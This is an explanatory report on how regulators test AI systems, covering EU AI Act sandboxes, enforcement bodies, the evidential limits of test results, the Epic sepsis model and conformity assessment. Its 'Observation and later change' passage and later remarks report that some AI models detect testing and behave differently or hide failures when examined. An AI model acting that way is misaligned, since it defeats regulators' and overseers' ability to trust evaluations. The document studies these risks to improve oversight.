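# Regulatory Testing of AI Systems Beyond Sandboxes

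## Supervision, sandboxes and other regulatory tests

Regulatory testing is the structured gathering of evidence about a system to inform a regulator's decision. A public authority may run the test itself or rely on tests by the system's developer or an outside auditor. Governments have long required such tests for medicines, cars and aircraft. They now want them for artificial intelligence, such as software that ranks job applicants, reads medical scans, steers vehicles or answers questions in ordinary language. Much of this software learns its behaviour from data, so inspectors cannot predict its behaviour just by reading the code. Someone has to test it and then judge how far the results apply to deployed behaviour, meaning what the system does with its real users, data and human operators.

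Testing is one part of supervision, the continuing work of making sure that firms follow the rules. In a repeating cycle, an authority detects a possible problem, judges whether it breaks a rule or defeats the rule's purpose, responds, and then checks whether the response had any effect. For example, a legislature might forbid programs that rank job applicants to disadvantage women. Supervision comes between making that rule and punishment, when a court or an authority fines a firm for a breach that has already happened. It involves noticing that a program scores women lower, finding out why, getting the firm to change it, and checking the program again after the change.

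Detection is often the weak point of supervision. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, give the example of sea fishing in England. Inspectors could check only a very small share of vessels and landings, so the quota system depended on fishermen to report their own catches. Fishermen under-reported on a large scale, and nobody could determine how many infringements went undetected. A supervisor who knows an AI system only through its developer's test reports is in a similar position.

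### Responsive regulation

Scholars of regulation argued for years over whether firms obey the law because they fear sanctions or because officials persuade them. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite called the dispute sterile in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation* and proposed that regulators use both methods, starting with persuasion. Their enforcement pyramid has persuasion at its base, followed by warnings, civil penalties, criminal penalties, licence suspension and, at the top, licence revocation. The regulator starts at the bottom with every firm, moves up when a firm fails to correct a problem, and moves back down when it cooperates. The threat of severe sanctions allows officials to use milder methods first. Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed a similar pyramid for whole industries, which begins with self-regulation and ends with detailed commands and automatic punishment.

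An official who works this way needs to know whether a firm is in breach and whether it is making a genuine effort to comply. Even a mild response may require stronger evidence than one would expect. Baldwin and Black note that British fisheries officials would issue some written warnings only if the evidence would probably stand up in court. The same problem arises with AI, where a disputed test result may be enough to start a conversation with a developer but far too little to justify taking the product off the market.

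The pyramid has drawn much criticism. Starting with mild measures makes little sense where the first failure could be catastrophic. Some firms follow their competitors and largely ignore the regulator. A firm overseen by several agencies may not know which one to follow. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that the pyramid can be unfair because the regulator's response depends on cooperation. A cooperative firm that has caused widespread harm can receive a light penalty, while an obstructive firm receives a harsh one for a minor breach. Some sanctions, such as revoking a major utility's licence, are also too drastic to be credible. The same could be true of withdrawing an AI model on which thousands of other businesses have built their products.

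Under risk-based regulation, inspectors go where the estimated danger is greatest, whatever the firm's attitude. The 2005 Hampton review urged all British regulators to adopt this approach. It directs scarce staff towards known problems, but the estimates rest on what the regulator already knows, so inspectors can miss new dangers, and many small risks can add up unnoticed. Hampton therefore recommended some random inspections as well.

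Baldwin and Black's proposal, "really responsive" regulation, widens the list of things a regulator should respond to. Besides the firm's compliance record, the list includes the firm's culture and assumptions, the regulator's institutional setting (its budget, legal powers and relations with other agencies), how different tools support or undermine one another, the regulator's own performance, and change in any of these. Baldwin and Black divide enforcement into five tasks: detecting bad conduct, developing tools to deal with it, applying the tools, assessing whether they worked, and modifying the approach. Work on one task can interfere with another. For example, a policy of prosecution may lead firms to stop volunteering information, so the regulator detects less bad conduct. This matters a good deal for AI because testers often depend on the developer for access.

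A regulator that follows this advice needs evidence about its own work as well as about firms. It has to estimate how much its checks miss and how far full compliance falls short of the rules' aims, because a firm can meet every written requirement and still cause the harm the legislature meant to prevent. Agencies commonly count inputs, such as inspections, or check that staff followed procedure, but they less often measure whether a programme met its goals. For example, counting the AI systems tested in a year measures an authority's effort, but not whether anyone is safer as a result.

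Baldwin and Black's framework is demanding. It is a grid of thirty boxes, each with one or more questions, and they acknowledge the concern that it requires more analysis than an agency has the time or money to do. Black and Baldwin later applied the same framework to risk-based inspection in *Really responsive risk-based regulation*. The pyramid is much easier to use, but a regulator can apply it correctly to each firm without ever learning that its tests check the wrong things.

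### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's guidance, sometimes with some rules relaxed. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) traces the idea to the United Kingdom's regulation of financial technology in 2016. Sandboxes later spread to energy, transport, telecommunications and health, and they remain popular with governments. The Brussels Times reported on 4 December 2026 that EU member states had agreed common principles for sandboxes (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*). The European Commission had proposed the principles in September, which *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) interprets as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

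The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has its own version of the sandbox. A firm and an authority agree on a plan that sets out objectives, methods, a timetable and safeguards. The firm then develops and tests its system while the authority supervises and advises, and some of the testing may take place in real-world conditions. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the firm's activities and results. Under Article 57 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the firm may use this report to help demonstrate compliance, and the bodies that check the system must take it "positively into account", though they need not treat it as conclusive.

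The Act relaxes penalties more than it relaxes rules. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* explains that participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from administrative fines but remain liable for damage to third parties. Critics think this liability may deter some developers.

In software engineering, a "sandbox" is an isolated computing environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. This kind of technical test environment supplies machines, data or a simulated setting, and it produces measurements. It needs no regulator, and its results have no legal weight of their own. A regulatory sandbox, by contrast, is a relationship with an authority. It may include a technical test environment, but some regulatory sandboxes offer legal advice and no testing. A product may therefore have been through a regulatory sandbox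 without anyone measuring how it behaves.

Even when a sandbox includes testing, it provides limited evidence because it covers few systems. Spain's began with 12 high-risk systems, and in August 2025 it was the only AI sandbox running under the Act in any of the 27 member states, as Marcelin reports. It was still the only one in May 2026. Entry is voluntary, so the authority learns little about firms that would rather avoid its attention. Marcelin adds that firms might choose the country with the least stringent scheme.

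The timing of sandbox tests further limits the evidence they provide. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, provides for sandbox work "for a limited time" before a system goes on the market or into service. A recruitment program might perform well for three months with two cooperative employers, but the sandbox would not show what happens a year later, after an update, at an employer whose staff have stopped questioning the rankings.

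Supporters often cite a study of the British financial sandbox, which found that participants raised significantly more capital after entry than comparable firms outside. The study is good evidence about investors, but it does not show whether the products were safer. The stronger argument for sandboxes is that regulators learn from them. Officials can watch a system being developed, ask its developers why they made a choice, and discover which legal requirements nobody knows how to apply. National authorities must report such lessons each year to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for the Act, but the Commission may read a firm's exit report only if the firm agrees.

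### Other ways to test

Other regulatory tests cover firms that never volunteer for a sandbox, or systems already in use. They differ in who does the testing, when, and how much of the system the tester can see.

The provider, the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market, usually carries out two of these tests before release. In a conformity assessment, the provider, or in some cases an independent organisation called a notified body, uses the technical documentation to check the system against legal requirements, often by applying agreed technical standards. In real-world testing, the provider has full access to its own system and tries it on real people or operations for a limited period.

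Outsiders and authorities can test AI systems before or after release. In a technical audit, an auditor examines a system's data, code, outputs or effects against stated criteria and reports a finding. The auditor may have the complete code or only an ordinary user's account. In a public evaluation, government staff run their own tests on a system or model, using whatever access the law or the developer gives them. A regulatory experiment tests a rule and may not need access to the software. An authority changes a requirement, or how it enforces one, for a planned period and observes what happens.

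Post-market monitoring begins when a system is released. The provider keeps collecting evidence of performance and harm, using its own records and reports from deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. Authorities can separately check products already on sale.

Each of these methods tests a particular version of a system under specific conditions, and whether the result holds in deployment depends on how closely those conditions match actual use.

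### Who enforces the EU AI Act, and from when

The AI Act has applied in stages since 2025. Its heaviest requirements concern high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. The second is systems built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, which the Act covers through Annex I. Separate duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and serve as the base for many systems.

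National authorities do much of the enforcement. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes the two kinds that every member state must designate. A notifying authority appoints and oversees the notified bodies that assess some high-risk systems before release. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market, and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Member states had to designate both by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27.

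The AI Office has sole authority over general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, it also supervises most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, made the underlying model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. For example, the AI Office will normally supervise a chatbot from the company that trained its underlying model, while a national authority supervises a chatbot that a retailer builds on someone else's model. Exceptions include systems that banks and police forces provide. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

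Three other bodies provide advice: a Board of member-state representatives, an Advisory Forum drawn from industry, civil society and academia, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). These channels may reveal problems that no scheduled test would have found.

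The amended timetable runs as follows.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
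| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a sandbox running, alone or with others |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules, originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, still lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems as published. The delay will have a lasting effect because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August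 2030. A recruitment program for private employers that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on sale for years, unaltered, without a conformity assessment under the Act.

The Commission already has enforcement powers over general-purpose models. It can demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission started with dialogue, the base of the enforcement pyramid. In the year before these powers took effect, the AI Office held what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers of the most advanced models about how they assess and reduce risks. By November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reported in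 *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

The AI Office now has its own graduated set of enforcement powers over the AI systems it supervises. It can send a simple request for information, which the firm may decline, or a binding one. It can inspect premises and order access to the system. If the firm offers commitments, the office can make them binding and close the case, then reopen it if the firm breaks them or gave misleading information. The more severe measures are corrective orders, fines and daily penalty payments. These powers largely fit Ayres and Braithwaite's model, except that the office does not have to start with the mildest measure. Dialogue before an order is optional, so the office can respond severely from the start when the danger is grave.

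Staffing may be the tighter limit. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers over models took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The amended Act entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

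## When a test result says something about deployed behaviour

Suppose a developer runs a recruitment program on 3,000 past job applications, finds no case in which it wrongly marks down a woman, and sends the result to a regulator. The regulator needs to know how the program will treat applicants next year, at companies that took no part in the test. The step from the test to those companies is an argument with five premises:

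1. The developer tested the same system that employers will use.
2. The test cases represent the cases that the system will meet in use.
3. The measure captures the harm that the regulator wants to prevent.
4. The system and its provider behave the same way whether or not anyone is checking.
5. Nothing relevant changes after the test.

If any of these is false, the program can pass its test and still do harm. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) note that system cards, the reports AI companies publish about new models, present safety conclusions alongside test results but rarely make clear how the results support the conclusions.

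### Models, systems and versions

A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus whatever is built around it, such as instructions, filters, databases and connections to other software. Two retailers might build customer-service chatbots on the same model, one that only answers questions about opening hours and another that can issue refunds. A test of the model alone would not show how much money the second chatbot might give away in refunds.

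Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that deployed AI rarely consists of a single model, and that failures can begin in data collection or in the links between components. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that the biggest weakness of benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for AI models, is that they leave out how people interpret and act on the output. For example, a small error in ranking job applicants can keep someone from getting an interview if recruiters read only the top ten names, but it may not matter if they read every application.

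A product can also exist in many versions, because providers release updates and deployers change settings, such as the score below which the program rejects an applicant. This premise is the easiest of the five to check. A regulator can ask for the version number and settings of the tested system, compare them with what customers receive, and repeat some of the tests through a customer's own account.

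### Test cases and measures

Test cases often look unlike ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two well-known collections of prompts written to provoke harmful answers with 9,089 messages that people had sent to chatbots. On one measure of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 against one another and only about 0.06 against the real messages. The collections could still be useful, since they may resemble the requests of real attackers, as their designers intended. Kaur knows of no large public record of real attacks that could be used to check this.

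A system's failures may cluster in a kind of case that is common in use but almost absent from the test. A recruitment program might handle every English CV correctly but misread most translated ones. If the test set contains only English CVs, a perfect score puts no limit on the failure rate at an employer with many foreign applicants. To draw any conclusion about that employer, the regulator has to assume something about how the test cases relate to the real ones.

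Small differences in wording can also change a test result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 25 rewrites of harmful queries and found that the chance of a harmful answer was sensitive to changes in wording that kept the meaning the same. It concluded that an estimate from a single query is a poor guide to a model's behaviour, although estimates from many queries together can predict the risk on new ones fairly accurately. The best evidence that a test result reflects deployed behaviour is a sample of cases from actual use, with separate results for each important group and location.

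Even with the right cases, a test can measure the wrong thing. For example, a developer might show that a recruitment program gives men and women the same average score, but if employers interview only the ten highest scorers, those ten could all be men. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out several ways to check a measure, such as whether it covers everything it is meant to measure or only the part that is easy to count, whether it agrees with related measures, and whether it predicts performance in deployment. A regulator will usually care most about prediction, and checking it requires records of what happened after earlier systems passed the same test.

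Counts from self-driving car tests can be accurate but misleading. Developers testing on California's roads had to report disengagements, meaning each time the automated system stopped driving. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that these reports were never meant for comparing companies, because each developer chose its own vehicles and routes. A low disengagement rate might be due to good software or to quiet roads.

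### Observation and later change

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. A provider can also alter the answers it gives an auditor, and some AI models now detect when someone is testing them. People may also behave differently when observed. For example, recruiters who know that researchers are watching may check a program's rankings more carefully than they would on a busy day.

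Repeating the same test will not reveal whether a model behaves differently in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One always succeeds in test-like conditions and always fails in ordinary ones, while the other succeeds half the time in both. Their average scores across the two conditions are identical. To tell the models apart, a tester has to present the same tasks in both settings and compare the results. A supervisor can also make unannounced checks or compare test results with records from ordinary use.

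The last premise concerns future events. Vadlamani and colleagues note that incoming data may shift, users may adapt to the system's outputs, and people may find unplanned uses. For example, applicants may learn which phrases a recruitment program scores highly. No test before release can rule these events out. A supervisor can decide in advance which changes will require a new test, and collect evidence after release to find out whether they have occurred.

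### The Epic sepsis model

Researchers have had an unusually good chance to examine these premises by studying a sepsis alert system used in US hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

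Epic reported that the model had an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83. This figure is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found a figure of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays.

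The Michigan researchers tested the model on different patients from those at the hospitals where Epic developed it, and they also changed the measure, so the fall in accuracy cannot be blamed on either change alone. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model could therefore be counted as predicting sepsis that doctors had already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health authorities and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

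There is cleaner evidence that the model's performance depended on the patients. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies of the original model and found an average of 0.65. One study covered nine hospitals in a single network, where results ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. In the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, affecting about 12 percent of patients, the model ranked patients little better than chance, so a national average would have been of little use to them.

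The 2021 result describes a model that Epic has since replaced. Version 2, released in 2022, uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. Version 2 scored between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the provider's figures were fairly accurate. In August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, while 95 had moved to version 2.

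A model can rank patients well by risk and still raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients whom version 2 flagged had sepsis. Staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises that the scores are unreliable at that stage. This removed 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

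Local tuning probably helps with differences between patients, but it makes the tested system harder to identify. Each of the four health systems ran its own tuned version, and Wong and colleagues could not say how the model performs without tuning. A hospital that installs version 2 will therefore run an untested model.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored a single tuned copy of version 2 on the same 198,494 hospital visits under three established definitions of sepsis, and got 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85. The mix of patients made an even larger difference. Under the definition used to train the model, the overall score was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Most visits in the full sample were by people who went home from the emergency department, and few of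 them had sepsis. These easy cases raise the overall score without making the model more useful to a doctor deciding about a patient on a ward.

Dutta and colleagues ran their test silently, with the software calculating scores every 15 minutes but not showing them to staff. This avoids a problem that Wong and colleagues had to consider because they studied the model after hospitals had started using it. Their definition of sepsis depended partly on whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert might prompt a doctor to order them, and the patient would then count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

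The model also ran unchanged for five and a half months in the silent test with no measured decline in weekly accuracy, which is good evidence that it was stable over that period. But a silent test cannot show whether doctors respond sensibly to alerts. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to find out whether the model saves lives, so a regulator interested in deaths from sepsis would still lack the most important measurement.

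### The rule of three

Even if all five premises hold, a test covers only a limited number of cases. The "rule of three" gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a test with no failures.

Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of no failure in one trial is 1 − *p*, so the chance of no failure in all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the upper bound at the conventional 95 percent confidence level, find the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

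(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had started to report new operations with no complications. They advised using it when there were more than 30 cases.

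After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean record would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. This does not mean that there is a 95 percent probability that the true rate is below 0.1 percent. If people use the system a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.1 percent would produce 1,000 failures a day. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but we cannot tell which from this test.

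Kaur applies the same arithmetic to current AI tests. The table shows how likely a system with the failure rate on the left is to pass with no failures. One of the collections described above has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 trials | Chance of a clean result, 2,100 trials | Trials needed to bring that chance down to about 5% |
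|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

These tests are therefore quite good at detecting common failures and almost useless for very rare ones, which matters most where a rare failure is catastrophic. Lin and colleagues note that severe crashes are so uncommon that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show a statistical difference in safety. The gap between testing and use is even wider for language models. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a typical evaluation has hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions every day. Failures that never appeared in testing can appear in use simply because they have more chances to occur.

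Jones and colleagues found a partial way round this. They estimated the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They then measured how the highest probabilities rose as they added queries, and extended the trend. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method is promising, but it relies on the ten riskiest queries in the sample, so an unlucky sample can skew the forecast. It also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source.

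The rule of three requires independent trials, but trials in AI tests often aren't independent. Testers commonly write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one correctly will probably handle the others too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within it. With groups of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 clean trials then count as about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 0.34 percent, or 3,400 failures a day. Kaur acknowledges that this correction is approximate, but clustering always weakens the evidence from a clean result.

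Test results can be more misleading when they share a cause. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, succeeds in every trial because the same server was working throughout, the trials provide no evidence about what happens when the server fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that bounds for agents can fail for this reason. They can also fail when testers start the agent from prepared situations that differ from those it reaches on its own.

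Hostile users pose a different problem because they look for failures and repeat whatever works. If each attempt to obtain dangerous instructions has a 0.1 percent chance of success, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Jones and colleagues found that a model that usually refuses a request may still give useful instructions if someone repeats the request often enough. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed in fewer attempts.

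Skilled testers can use the same approach. Kaur considers a red team, a group that plays the attackers, whose full campaign would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. One failed campaign would be as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on an ordinary benchmark for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign counts as one trial even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt is based on the answer to the last. The percentages are illustrative and are difficult to establish for a real team, but they show why a regulator should ask how well a test separates safe systems from unsafe ones before asking for more prompts.

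### Capability and tendency

A regulator may want to know whether a system can do something (a capability) or how often it does it (a tendency), and these call for different evidence. If testers get a chatbot to produce working instructions for a poison, and can reproduce the result, they have shown that this version has the capability, but not whether ordinary users would receive such instructions once in ten conversations or once in ten million. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that when a system behaves differently in deployment, claims about what it can do under the test conditions still hold, but claims about how often it does it become weaker.

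The type of harm determines whether evidence of capability or of tendency matters more. For poison instructions, evidence of capability may be enough to justify action, since one determined person could exploit it. For a recruitment program, the regulator mainly needs evidence of how strongly it tends to discriminate in ordinary use, because that is what harms applicants, and almost any program that reads CVs could be made to discriminate under contrived conditions.

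Failing to find a capability is much weaker evidence than finding one, because the testers may have used a poor procedure. Kaur recommends that testers first try their procedure on a reference model known to have the capability. If they cannot elicit the capability from that model, their failure to find it in the new model means little. Kaur reports that AI companies routinely build such reference models, but almost none publish how often their procedures succeed on them.

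### Making a narrower claim

One might object that no test could satisfy all five premises, because providers will update their software, users will do unexpected things, and nobody can yet observe next year's cases. On this view, all test results are worthless as evidence about deployment, and regulators should stop relying on them.

The objection is right about broad claims such as "the system is safe", but a narrower claim needs fewer assumptions. The sepsis study, for example, supports the claim that version 2, as tuned by the MetroHealth system in Ohio, ranked patients there with an accuracy of 0.92 between October 2023 and October 2024, under one definition of sepsis and with certain early cases excluded. Another hospital can see from these details what it would have to check before expecting the same result.

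Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write down such conditions in an "evaluation contract" before interpreting any data from deployed systems. The contract connects the measurement to the claim, and the claim then includes the users, places and conditions that the contract covers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers not to write that AI improves a result without specifying what participants received, what the study estimated and over what period.

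If testers put a system under more pressure than its users will, the failure rate in the test should be an upper limit on the rate in use, even though test and use differ. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this reasoning, but it requires evidence that the test is harsher. The reasoning gives false reassurance when a system hides its failures under test. If a model misbehaves in 5 percent of tests and 20 percentage points more often in use, its real rate is 25 percent, but it would appear to meet a limit of 10 percent.

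Kaur puts the narrower claim in numbers. After 520 independent prompts with no harmful answers, a company may say with 95 percent confidence that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57 percent. Kaur thinks companies should publish this figure instead of reporting only that they saw no harm. How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator initially thinks a system is equally likely to have a given harm rate or half that rate, and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, 915 trials without harm would justify release. If it is 1 in 10,000, the regulator would need 92,097.

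A claim about a test result can be too narrow to support approval for wider use. Good results at one hospital do not justify selling a product to every hospital in the country, however carefully the researchers describe them. In such cases, the regulator can ask for tests elsewhere, limit approval to the conditions the evidence covers, or approve the wider use while requiring the provider to collect the missing evidence.

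## Conformity assessment against standards

Providers of most high-risk AI systems in the EU will rely on conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a system meets specified requirements before it goes on sale. No public authority will test these systems before then. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes that lawmakers took the AI Act's approach from EU product safety law and chose not to have an authority evaluate and authorise each system.

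The Act's requirements concern risk management, data, technical documents, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An assessor can check them with three kinds of evidence:

- A product test runs the system and measures what it does. For a recruitment program, an assessor might submit 500 CVs in the original language and in translation and compare the scores.
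- A review of the technical documentation examines how the provider built and tested the system, for example where the 500 CVs came from and what the provider did about the errors it found.
- An audit of the quality management system examines the company's procedures, such as who has to approve an update and what happens when a rejected applicant complains.

Excellent procedures do not guarantee a good program, and a careless company can produce one by luck. A product test is therefore the best evidence about the version being assessed. An audit of the procedures is better evidence about future versions, because the same procedures will produce them.

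### Who has to assess what

Article 43 of the Act determines who carries out the assessment. The table shows the rules after amendment by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union.

| Type of system | Example | Who assesses it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | Software that infers emotions from faces | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant standards; otherwise a notified body |
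| Other listed uses | Recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring | The provider |
| Products under most EU safety laws that Annex I lists | Medical devices, lifts | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |
| Products under the remaining laws in Annex I | Cars, aircraft, machinery | Outside Article 43; the law for each sector decides |

The provider of a recruitment program must use internal control, the procedure in Annex VI. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, that its technical documentation shows the program complies with the rules for high-risk systems, and that its development process and monitoring plans match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, and nobody outside the company has to review the program first. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the Commission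 can later require assessment by notified bodies for these uses too, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

Biometric systems face stricter rules. Their providers may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission can adopt as a substitute. A provider must go to a notified body if no standards or specifications exist, or if it has applied only part of a standard. The provider can choose any notified body, but a market surveillance authority takes on that role if the system is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution.

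Since the amendment, the AI Office has been responsible for third-party assessments of the high-risk systems it supervises. The Commission must delegate this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The provider still pays the notified body directly.

The product-law route applies to medical devices, among others. The manufacturer follows the procedure in the medical device rules, and the assessor also checks the AI Act's requirements. If the product law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, the manufacturer may do so only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Notified bodies that already assess these products can also assess the AI in them if earlier checks of those bodies covered certain requirements for independence and expertise. They must apply for designation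 under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The adopted amendment closed a gap on this route by requiring both an audit of the company and an examination of its AI system. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body, showed in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that the original Act allowed notified bodies to assess the AI in some products without auditing the company behind it. The Commission's first proposal for the amendment would have allowed the reverse for some products, an audit of the company without an examination of the AI system.

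A product's AI normally counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires a third-party assessment, and most of those laws predate the Act and were written without AI in mind. Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made medical devices, most of which need no third-party assessment even when they belong to a high-risk class. The Act's high-risk requirements therefore don't apply to the AI in those devices, however dangerous a failure would be.

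### What a notified body may inspect

According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body starts by examining the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Where relevant to its task, it also has a right to full access, including remote access, to the data the provider used for training, validation and testing.

The notified body can also ask for more evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. For example, if a provider tested an emotion-recognition system mostly on young, light-skinned faces, the notified body might run the system on a broader set of photographs.

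A notified body can access the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of verifying conformity, found them insufficient and submitted a reasoned request. This restriction matters little for most questions about accuracy, because testers can measure errors by running the finished system. It matters more if they suspect that a system behaves differently under test, since they may then need to examine the model's internal workings.

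A system that passes receives a certificate that identifies it and states any conditions. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may run further tests. The provider must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they need a new assessment.

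These powers are only useful to an assessor who understands the technology. The amended Act therefore requires a notified body's designation to specify which kinds of system the body may assess, using separate codes for biometric uses, regulated products and underlying technologies. Different codes cover generative AI, systems that process images, and emerging technologies, including AI agents.

### Harmonised standards

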